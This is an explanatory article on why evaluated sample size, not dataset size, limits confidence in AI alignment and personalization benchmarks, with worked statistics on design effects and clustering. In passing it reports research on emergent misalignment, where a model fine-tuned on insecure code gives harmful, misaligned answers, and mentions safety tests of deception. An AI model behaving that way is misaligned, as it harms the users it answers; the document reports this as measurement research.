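# Dataset size and effective sample size in AI alignment and personalization evaluations

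## What is the difference between a dataset's size and an evaluation's sample size?

An evaluation's sample size is the number of cases on which researchers test an AI system. It is often far smaller than the dataset behind the work. The difference matters in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, and particularly in research on personalization, which fits a language model's answers to an individual user rather than to an average one. Papers in these fields commonly emphasize a *headline size*, the number of examples, conversations, ratings or users in the dataset, but compare methods on an *evaluated sample*, the cases used in the test. How far a reader can trust the comparison depends on the size of the evaluated sample and on whether its cases are independent of one another.

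### What the papers measure

Most results in this literature are proportions: out of so many cases, the share in which something happened.

Preference accuracy is one such proportion. It is calculated from *preference pairs*, each containing two responses to one prompt and a label showing which response a person or model preferred. The system under test gets a pair right if it ranks the preferred response higher. That system is often a *reward model*, which is trained to predict which response people prefer. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the measure alignment accuracy and notes that it requires many high-quality reference pairs.

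Measuring a *win rate* requires new responses. Two methods answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and a method's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The judge may be a person, but researchers often use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades or compares responses in a person's place. In personalization work, they give the AI judge a description of a user, called a persona, and ask it to choose on that user's behalf. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) regard the results as simulations of user satisfaction and found no evaluation scheme shared across the field.

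In safety evaluations, researchers give a model risky requests or staged scenarios and report how often it fails by complying with a harmful request or deceiving someone.

A dataset's contents limit which of these measures it can support, whatever its size. *POPI* (2025), which presents a method for inferring a user's preferences as text, reports only accuracy on AlignX, a large collection of forum discussions. A win rate would have required giving the judge a held-out description of each user, but AlignX contains only labelled pairs.

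### The units a paper can count

One dataset can have several correct sizes, depending on which unit is counted. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because it defines each unit carefully. Participants held conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a sliding scale. Up to four models responded to a participant's opening message. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn.

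| Unit | What one unit is | Number in PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| User | one participant | 1,500 |
| Conversation | one participant's exchange with the models, over several turns | 8,011 |
| Interaction | one human message with the set of responses to it | 27,172 |
| Utterance | one human message, one response and its score | 68,371 |
| Preference pair | two responses to the same message, one scored higher | up to about 67,000 |

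The last row is calculated from the other counts. Four responses to an opening message form six pairs, and two responses to a later message form one. If every opening message drew four responses and no scores tied, the 8,011 opening messages and 19,161 later messages would yield 67,227 pairs. A paper could accurately report all six pairs from an opening message, but they contain no more information than the four scores that produced them.

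An evaluation also has a number of judgements and a number of repeated runs. A judgement is one verdict by a person or an AI judge, so five judges who look at the same pair produce five judgements. A repeated run is another attempt by the same model at the same question. Ten attempts at each of 400 questions produce 4,000 scores but still cover only 400 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that pooling all such scores violates the usual error formula's assumption that draws are independent.

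The literature has no standard unit for dataset size. Guan and colleagues' table of training datasets has a single size column, which lists PRISM at 8,010, evidently its number of conversations minus one. By that count PRISM is smaller than PersonalLLM, listed at 10,402, but counted in utterances it would be more than six times larger than PersonalLLM. The names of the units also vary. Xie and colleagues describe PRISM as 8,011 "interactions", but in the PRISM paper that word refers only to a different unit, of which the dataset has 27,172.

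### Training data and test data

Developers also divide data by use. They fit a model's parameters on a training set and use a validation set to choose between model versions and settings. They hold back the test set until the end, then publish the model's score on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, presents this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. In his account, model builders may do whatever they like with the training set, and models are ranked by their scores on the test set.

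Evaluation data is kept separate from training data because a model can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can establish, therefore requires evaluation data to be independent of the models. Validation data violates this condition less obviously. If a team tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score, part of that score is luck that will not carry over to new cases.

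A larger training set usually yields a better model, though with diminishing returns, and it can cover kinds of users and topics that a small one would miss. It is fair to advertise, for example, that PRISM's participants came from 75 countries. A team can also show that scale helps by training one model on 10,000 examples and another on a million, then scoring both on the same test set. A data mining course at Leiden University's computer science institute (LIACS) teaches that splitting a fixed amount of data involves a trade-off, because more training data gives a better model while more test data gives a more accurate estimate of how good the model is.

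A larger training set does not make that estimate more accurate. The model is fixed once training ends, but its score on 400 test cases still depends on which 400 the researchers happened to draw. Similarly, a student who has read a thousand books will probably do better in an exam than one who has read ten, but if the exam has ten questions, both students' scores are based on ten answers.

### A test score as an estimate

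Researchers usually use test cases to learn about other cases like them. Miller makes this explicit by treating an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a "super-population", an imaginary, unlimited stock of similar questions. The score on the drawn questions then estimates the score on the whole stock.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two meanings of a single accuracy figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed list of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. An interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for chance in which questions were included, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a claim concerns only the fixed list, the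 standard calculation below overstates the uncertainty. But a paper that recommends one personalization method over another is generalizing to other prompts and other people. Guan and colleagues criticize current personalization benchmarks for lacking protocols to test whether results carry over from some users to others.

The size of the sampling error follows from a short derivation. Let p be the true proportion of successes in the population, and suppose that researchers draw n cases independently. Each case scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average score is p. The variance of a single score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n turns it into a proportion and divides the variance by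 n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Analysts don't know p, so they use the observed proportion. When scores can fall between 0 and 1, as ratings can, they use the measured variance of the scores instead of p(1 − p).

With enough cases, the average of independent scores follows a bell-shaped normal distribution closely, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. This gives the basic 95% *confidence interval*: the observed score, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% describes the procedure. If researchers drew new samples again and again and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For an observed score of 50%, the formula gives:

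| Test cases | Standard error | Margin either side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 40.2% to 59.8% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 45.1% to 54.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 49.0% to 51.0% |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many test cases. The margin is widest at a score of 50%, and with 400 cases it falls from 4.9 points there to 2.9 at a score of 90%. Training data can therefore narrow the margin indirectly, since a better model may score closer to 100%, but this effect is modest. Even a rise from 50% to 90% narrows the margin only as much as having 2.8 times as many test cases would.

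The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the cases are a random sample of the population, which they rarely are in practice. Kirk and colleagues recruited English-speaking crowdworkers through an online platform and acknowledge that their sample, though broad, skews White, Western and educated. Recruiting ten times as many participants from the same pool would narrow the interval around that pool's score, but it would not bring the score closer to the one for people in general.

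### From a million examples to 400 test cases

In a hypothetical example, a team collects 1,000,000 preference pairs from 20,000 users, fifty from each. This size is realistic, since Guan and colleagues list AlignX at 1,311,622 examples. The team trains a personalized model on the pairs from 19,000 users, uses another 500 users for validation, and keeps the last 500 for testing.

That leaves 25,000 pairs for the test, but to measure a win rate, the team must generate two new responses for every test case and pay for an AI judge's verdict. To save money, it picks 40 of the 500 test users at random and ten prompts from each, so the evaluated sample is 400 test cases. The judge prefers the personalized response to the ordinary one in 232 of them, a win rate of 58%. The paper's abstract mentions a dataset of one million examples and a win rate of 58%.

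The 95% interval around that 58% depends heavily on which count goes into the formula as n:

| Count used as n | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 examples | 57.9% to 58.1% |
| 400 test cases | 53.2% to 62.8% |
| 40 users | 42.7% to 73.3% |

The first row is a mistake, since the judge did not evaluate a million contests. Choosing between the other two rows is harder, and the team's conclusion depends on that choice. A win rate of 50% would mean that personalization made no difference. The interval excludes 50% with 400 cases but not with 40.

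The ten cases from one user form a *cluster*, a group of test cases that share a source. If the model gets all ten cases right for some users and all ten wrong for others, the first result from each user predicts the other nine, and the team has in effect made 40 observations. If one user's cases are no more alike than cases from different users, it has made 400. Evaluations usually fall between these extremes, on what Miller describes as a sliding scale. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the evaluated sample. Here it is between 40 and 400, and survey statisticians calculate it using a quantity called the design effect. How precisely the team can support its claim depends on the effective sample size, which a reader can't work out from the abstract.

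If the team claimed only that the method works for these 40 people, differences between users would no longer add sampling error, and the 400 cases would give an interval at least as narrow as the one in the middle row. For a claim about users in general, the team could have gotten a more precise estimate from the same number of judged cases by drawing 400 of the 500 available test users and taking one prompt from each.

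## How many test cases do alignment papers use, and do they report uncertainty?

Outside personalization, widely used alignment evaluations contain between 80 and about 3,000 test cases, and some tests of model behaviour use fewer than a dozen distinct questions. Most benchmark papers do not report how uncertain their scores are. In an audit of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, 16% used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test.

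### Preference training and reward models

Preference optimization trains a model on preference pairs to make it more likely to give the kind of response people preferred. The training sets are large. For example, UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, contains more than a million pieces of feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4 on about 250,000 responses to about 64,000 prompts.

The test sets are much smaller. Meng, Xia and Chen introduced a training method called SimPO in 2024. They trained models on UltraFeedback and compared them on three standard sets of prompts: AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80). On the first two, an AI judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, which gives a win rate. On MT-Bench, the judge usually grades each response from 1 to 10.

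Reward-model benchmarks are larger because the reward model only has to score existing responses. RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 preference pairs, but 984 of them come from 164 programming problems, each repeated in six programming languages. Its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model picks the best of four responses.

### Tests of model behaviour

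Behavioural tests often give a model the same few questions or scenarios many times. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. On the eight questions in their main result, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The share was much lower on a larger set of questions fixed in advance, a difference that more answers to the same eight questions would not have revealed.

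The unit of analysis can also be a type of failure. Anthropic had AI agents develop methods for correcting ten alignment failures in other models, and reported that the best methods significantly reduced all ten. A prediction about an eleventh failure is based on ten cases, however many prompts were used to measure each one.

SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot flawed methodology before anyone runs the study. Most of its labels are proxies derived from reviewers' comments. Experts judged 327 of the proposals directly, so the sample size for any claim about agreement with those experts is 327.

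The table lists these evaluations along with TASTE, a 2026 benchmark discussed below. The last column, calculated for this reference, gives the 95% margin of error for a score of 50%, assuming the cases are independent.

| Evaluation | Year | Headline size | Evaluated sample | Distinct prompts or items | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO on MT-Bench | 2024 | over 1,000,000 pieces of feedback | 160 graded responses | 80 questions | not a proportion |
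| SimPO on Arena-Hard | 2024 | same | 500 comparisons | 500 prompts | 4.4 points |
| SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 | 2024 | same | 805 comparisons | 805 prompts | 3.5 points |
| RewardBench | 2024 | 2,985 pairs | 2,985 pairs | at most 2,165 problems or prompts | 1.8 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | 1,865 prompts | 1,865 prompts | 1,865 prompts | 2.3 points |
| Emergent misalignment, main test | 2025 | 6,000 training examples | repeated answers | 8 questions | depends on how much the questions differ |
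| SoundnessBench | 2026 | 1,099 proposals | 1,099, of which experts judged 327 | 1,099 proposals | 3.0 points (5.4 for the 327) |
| TASTE | 2026 | 135 proposals | 92 pairs | 50 proposals | 10.2 points |

The 2024 rows are older, but their prompt sets shaped how later papers compare methods. AlpacaEval's software calculates a standard error and Arena-Hard's calculates a 95% confidence interval, so a paper that uses either tool without reporting its uncertainty figure leaves out a number its authors already had.

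### A worked case: TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research. A model reads two short research proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher rated higher. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

The benchmark contains 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. A Claude model wrote 80 proposals per question, which were then filtered in successive rounds. Ten safety researchers rated the remaining proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first rated alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings, which produced 1,071 overall scores.

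Any two proposals rated by the same researcher can form a pair, so there were thousands of possible pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only those where the researcher reported strong confidence on both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, with one proposal appearing 40 times and another 36 times. They then capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

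Each model judged every pair four times, in both proposal orders, with and without the research question. Baig and colleagues averaged the four predictions into one verdict, so the sample size is 92 pairs, not 368. They report this number in the opening summary of their blog post, where few papers put their sample size.

#### How precise is a score of 60%?

A score of 60% on 92 pairs means about 55 correct answers. The standard error is √(0.598 × 0.402 / 92), or 5.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 49.8% to 69.8%. That range extends from chance level to a large part of the way toward the human estimate.

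The same arithmetic gives the range of scores compatible with guessing. A model that guesses at random gets 46 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so 95% of the time it gets between 37 and 55 right, or about 40% to 60%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other 18 models as within two standard deviations of it. Fable 5's margin is very small. An undecided prediction earns half a point, so a score that rounds to 60% could be 55 correct, which is just inside the range for guessing, or 55.5, which is just outside it.

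Fable 5 also had the highest score of the 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would get 55 or more right would be about 52%. This figure is rough because real models have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes, but the top score among 19 models is weaker evidence than the same score from a single model chosen in advance.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result is not just luck. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as reasoning effort increased, and from 46% to 58% in a separate format where it scored one proposal at a time. But all these scores use the same 92 labels, so they support one another less than results on new pairs would.

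The human figure is also uncertain. It comes from 85 pairs, since the other seven gave only ties. If the 85 were independent, the figure's interval would run from about 68% to 86%. To check how much the figure depended on which pairs the cap removed, Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random and got figures from 70% to 82%.

#### How independent are the 92 pairs?

The intervals above assume that the pairs are independent, but they are not, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 distinct proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so 40 of the pairs include one of the four. If a model badly overrates one of these four, it can get all ten of that proposal's pairs wrong, which lowers its score by 11 points.

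Baig and colleagues tested for this by removing those 40 pairs. Fable 5 scored 62% on the remaining 52, about the same as before. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, fell from 56% to 40%. These percentages imply that Haiku was right on about three quarters of the 40 pairs with a recurring proposal, so its overall score depended on judging a few proposals correctly.

The labels also come from only six of the ten researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92, and the top two together supplied 65. The 77% comes from checking the labels against the other researchers' ratings. Still, a model could lose points by disagreeing with one person's taste.

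If such clustering made the 92 pairs worth 50 independent ones, for example, the interval around 60% would run from 46% to 73%. The next section explains how to calculate this effect. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of pairs and their limited independence restrict what anyone can learn from testing variations on the benchmark. For instance, they found that hiding the research question improved models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three pairs.

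#### Newer models and scores below chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The nine released after Fable 5 all scored lower than it did, including Anthropic's Opus 5 (51%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol (48%).

Ninety-two pairs are too few to show that newer models are worse judges of research than Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 9 points lower than Fable 5. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on that gap would be 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 23 points in Fable 5's favour to 5 points in Opus 5's. Both models answered the same pairs, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would need each model's answer to every pair.

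A score "below chance" can be either below 50% or below the range expected from guessing. A score of 45% is below 50% but well within that range. To fall below the range, a model must get 36 or fewer pairs right, a score of 39% or less. A model with no information about research quality would score about 50%, so a reliably lower score means that the model's answers depend on something that also influenced the raters, but in the opposite direction. Reversing those answers would give a score above chance.

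On the 52 TASTE pairs without the four recurring proposals, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27%, more than three standard errors below chance if the pairs are independent. Baig and colleagues find that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the research question, which the raters had been told to disregard. This bias could produce scores below chance, so a low score on TASTE may reflect a model's disagreement with a handful of raters more than its judgement in general.

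### What audits have found

The most detailed audit is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for benchmarks of language models reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

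Of the 445 papers, about 71 (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other 374 or so presented differences between models without indicating how large a difference chance alone could produce.

The 16% overstates good practice because it includes any kind of uncertainty estimate. Bean and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and credit it with reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. Those standard deviations measure the variation between runs on the same problems, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems.

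In the same audit, only 17.1% of benchmarks had any test cases drawn at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. More than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever data was readily available. The standard error formula assumes random sampling, so for most of these benchmarks even a correctly calculated confidence interval would leave out the error from how test cases were selected.

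Three features of the audit limit how far its 16% applies to alignment papers. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, about 36, measured alignment. The audit covered papers that introduce benchmarks, but many claims that one method beats another appear in papers that only use them. It also excluded work that companies publish without peer review, which includes much of the safety testing of leading models. The coding was also imperfect. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But counting error bars probably takes less judgement than answering most of the other questions, and misclassifying a few dozen papers would not turn 16% into a majority.

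An earlier audit, *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024), similarly found that most of the 24 well-known AI benchmarks it assessed did not report the statistical significance of their results.

### Why evaluations are small

Expert labels take a lot of time. In TASTE, four researchers each spent 90 minutes rating the proposals for each group of five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. The 45 questions therefore took 90 researcher-hours, or nearly an hour for each of the 92 pairs that remained. Even so, a commenter on the paper's LessWrong post calculated that each proposal got only about ten minutes of a researcher's attention, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. With a fixed budget, giving each proposal more time would mean rating fewer of them.

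Human baselines take a lot of time to collect for the same reason. To compare its AI agents with people, Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each, for a total of up to 224 hours.

Discarding data can also be sensible. Before discussion, the TASTE researchers' preferences agreed with those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that they still held with strong confidence after discussion. Suppose that each judgement is correct with probability q, independently of the others. Errors in the labels then shrink a model's lead over chance by a factor of 2q − 1, so the value of a label, measured in sample size, is proportional to (2q − 1)². Two judgements agree with probability A = q² + (1 − q)², so (2q − 1)² equals 2A − 1. This gives 0.06 for the unfiltered labels and 0.36 for the filtered ones, so under these assumptions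 one filtered label is about as informative as six unfiltered ones. The ratio is rough, since the 53% is itself uncertain by several points.

AI judges are cheaper. AlpacaEval's developers put the cost of one evaluation at under $10. Fees add up when a team tests many versions of a model, but at that price they rarely justify limiting a paper's main comparison to 80 or 100 prompts. Convention is probably a stronger reason than cost. Authors use the standard prompt set at its standard size so that they can compare their scores with published ones.

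Small samples are easier to justify in tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Someone has to build each scenario, the agent may work on it for hours, and a person often has to read the record to decide what happened. If one run costs $50, 400 runs cost $20,000 for each model, and the result still has a margin of error of up to 4.9 percentage points. Realistic tasks are the most expensive to build, which may partly explain why Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of benchmarks.

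### When a small sample is enough

A small sample can show that a behavior occurs. On the eight questions Betley and colleagues used, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the version trained on insecure code gave them about a fifth of the time. Eight questions are enough to show that this training can cause misalignment outside coding, but too few to estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

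A few cases are also enough to detect a large difference. A model that matched TASTE's labels 77% of the time, as often as the human researchers did, would usually get between 63 and 79 of the 92 pairs right. A model that gets 46 right is clearly below that level, even with a generous allowance for overlap between pairs. The 92 pairs are therefore enough to show that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which scored near chance, predict these labels less accurately than other researchers can, but too few to rank models that score between 45% and 60%.

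A small sample is also enough when the claim covers only the cases tested, as when a developer checks whether an update fixed 30 known failures. Researchers can also save money by using a small pilot to eliminate methods that perform very badly, as long as they then test the remaining methods on a larger set of new cases.

Most papers that compare alignment methods instead claim that one good method is a few points better than another on prompts in general. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on most of the test sets in the table. Safety claims about rare failures are even harder to support, because a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations will probably not appear in a test of 100.

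## Why can thousands of judgements carry the information of a hundred?

Judgements that share a source tend to agree, so each new one adds less information than the one before. A thousand judgements made on behalf of ten users mostly describe the tastes of those ten people. How much information is lost depends on how many judgements come from each source and how similar they are. Survey statisticians have had a formula for this loss since at least the 1960s, and AI researchers have recently begun to apply it to their evaluations.

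### The design effect

Suppose that each score is the sum of an overall average, an amount that every case in the cluster shares, and an amount particular to the case. A user who likes personalized responses raises the scores of all ten of that user's prompts, for example, while an unusually hard prompt lowers only its own. Call the variance of the shared part B, for between clusters, and the variance of the particular part W, for within clusters. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

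ρ = B / (B + W)

It is also the correlation between two cases from the same cluster, because the shared part is all they have in common.

In the earlier hypothetical evaluation, with ten cases from each of 40 users and a win rate of 58%, the variance of a single verdict is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.244. If ρ is 0.1, a tenth of that variance lies between users, so users' own win rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. A user one standard deviation below average would prefer the personalized response 42% of the time, and a user one standard deviation above average would prefer it 74% of the time.

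The effect on precision follows from adding up the scores. Let each of k clusters contain m cases, so that n = km, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of its m variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of cases. There are m(m − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so the cluster's total has variance mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The clusters are independent of one another, so their variances add up to nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing the grand total by n gives the average score and divides the variance by n²:

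variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent cases the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and all n cases count in full. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m and the effective sample size is n/m, the number of clusters. For the hypothetical evaluation, the formula fills in the range between 40 and 400:

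| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 53.2% to 62.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 276 | 52.2% to 63.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 51.3% to 64.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 108 | 48.7% to 67.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 42.7% to 73.3% |

The interval includes 50% once ρ exceeds about 0.19. The team can estimate ρ from its own verdicts. Users' averages over m cases have variance B + W/m, so subtracting W/m from the observed variance of those averages leaves B.

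Collecting more cases from the same k clusters raises the effective sample size only towards a limit of k/ρ. With 40 users and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 400, and a hundred prompts per user, or 4,000 verdicts, would be worth only 367 independent ones. For a single cluster the limit is 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) expresses this limit as a required sample size that becomes infinite when the desired effective size reaches 1/ρ.

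When clusters differ in size, m becomes a weighted average, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, so the largest clusters matter most. In TASTE, two of the six researchers supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 labels, which makes the weighted average at least 25. An intraclass correlation of less than 0.04 within each researcher's pairs would then be enough to reduce the effective sample size from 92 to 50.

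### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a formula that works for clusters of any size and does not require a separate estimate of ρ:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different cases i and j from the same cluster. If two cases both score above average, or both below, the product of their differences from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If cases in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

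Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains the same maths questions in several languages. A design effect is a ratio of variances, so squaring Miller's ratios gives the last two columns:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
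|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives only about a third as much information, partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has between three and four.

### How much clustering costs in practice

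DiagnosticIQ is a benchmark of 6,690 multiple-choice questions about repairing industrial equipment. IBM researchers and their collaborators generated the questions from 118 rules written by experts. A rule might pair a set of sensor readings with the faults that could explain them. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 for the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule. This gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

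Their other results suggest that this correction is too severe. A model got every question from a rule right, or every one wrong, only 7.3% of the time, whereas with a ρ near 0.9 that would happen for most rules. The models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.222 across rules, which is a variance of 0.049. Single answers from a model that is right 75% of the time have a variance of 0.19, so ρ for that model could be at most about 0.26. The published 0.896 probably describes averages over a whole rule, which are much more stable than single answers. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals with the rule as the unit. These were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500.

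Even a loss of that size affects how to read the leaderboard. One ranking in the paper treats questions as independent and gives the top model a "small but statistically distinguishable" lead. But a test with one observation per rule gave a p-value of 0.51 for the difference between the top two models, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the leading models are not statistically separable.

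A small intraclass correlation can also sharply reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether an AI judge's verdict on an item shifts after a conversation full of "yes" or "no" verdicts on other items. Twelve models judged 63 items (pieces of code, forum comments and meals). Combining repeated answers under the same conditions reduced 84,088 model calls to 8,387 observations, or about 133 per item. The intraclass correlation within items was only 0.066, but the design effect was nearly 10, and Temkit estimated the effective sample size at about 870.

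That figure applies to claims about how these twelve models would judge new items. For claims about language models in general, the models are also a sample. Temkit estimated a lower correlation within models, 0.026, but each model contributed about 699 observations. The same formula gives an effective sample size of about 440 when models are the clusters, and about 300 when both items and models count as sources of variation.

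Temkit also used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole items at random with replacement and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. The resulting interval was about as wide as 2,400 independent observations would give, which is narrower than the 870 figure implies. Temkit's main finding, an average shift of about five percentage points, holds under either correction. The evidence from forum comments alone is weaker. An ordinary test gave a p-value below one in ten million, but the interval from resampling the 21 comments just included zero.

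Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss directly by drawing many test sets and observing how much the scores varied. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which produces variants of school maths problems from templates. A small maths model answered them all, and Qiu then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems in each of four ways, with the same mix of difficulty every time:

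| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in all four rows, because their formula depends on the number of problems and not on where the problems came from. With ten templates, a 95% interval contained the true value about half the time, and two equally good models tested on different sets could easily score 10 points apart.

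The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so the formula gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten templates, and the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation should then grow by a factor of 2.8, the square root of 7.7, but it grew by a factor of 3.5. Qiu traced the difference to the first row, where each set uses 100 of the 250 available templates. Such sets overlap heavily, so their scores vary less than those of independent draws would. This also explains why 99% of the intervals in that row were right.

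Clustering reduces the effective sample size much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Two tasks from one repository can involve quite different bugs, while two variants of a maths template require the same reasoning. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and found a median intraclass correlation of 0.034, which fell to 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty. Scores on 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so the 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

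Low correlations like these are safe to ignore only when clusters are small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined score differences between models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median intraclass correlation was 0.001, which still gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair of models whose gap came mainly from particular subjects, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, so about 12,000 questions gave only as much information as about 380 independent ones.

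### Choosing the cluster

The right cluster depends on what the researchers want to generalize to. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites the econometrician Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the principle that whether to cluster depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatments, not only on whether scores are correlated.

| The claim is about | Cluster | What the cases share |
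|---|---|---|
| new users | user | one person's tastes |
| new prompts | prompt | one request, answered several times |
| new kinds of problem | template or rule | one underlying solution |
| new situations | scenario | one setting, in several versions |
| new languages | language | the model's command of that language |

One dataset can fit several rows. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 questions, each in ten languages. Miller clustered them by question, which suits a claim about new maths questions in the same ten languages. For a claim about languages in general, the data has only ten clusters, one per language. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured how scores vary between and within languages on XQuAD, a reading test in several languages. Four models' scores had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between languages, but repeating the test within one language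 moved them by only about 1 point. If the standard deviation between languages is 9 points, an average over ten languages has a standard error of nearly 3 points, however many questions each language has.

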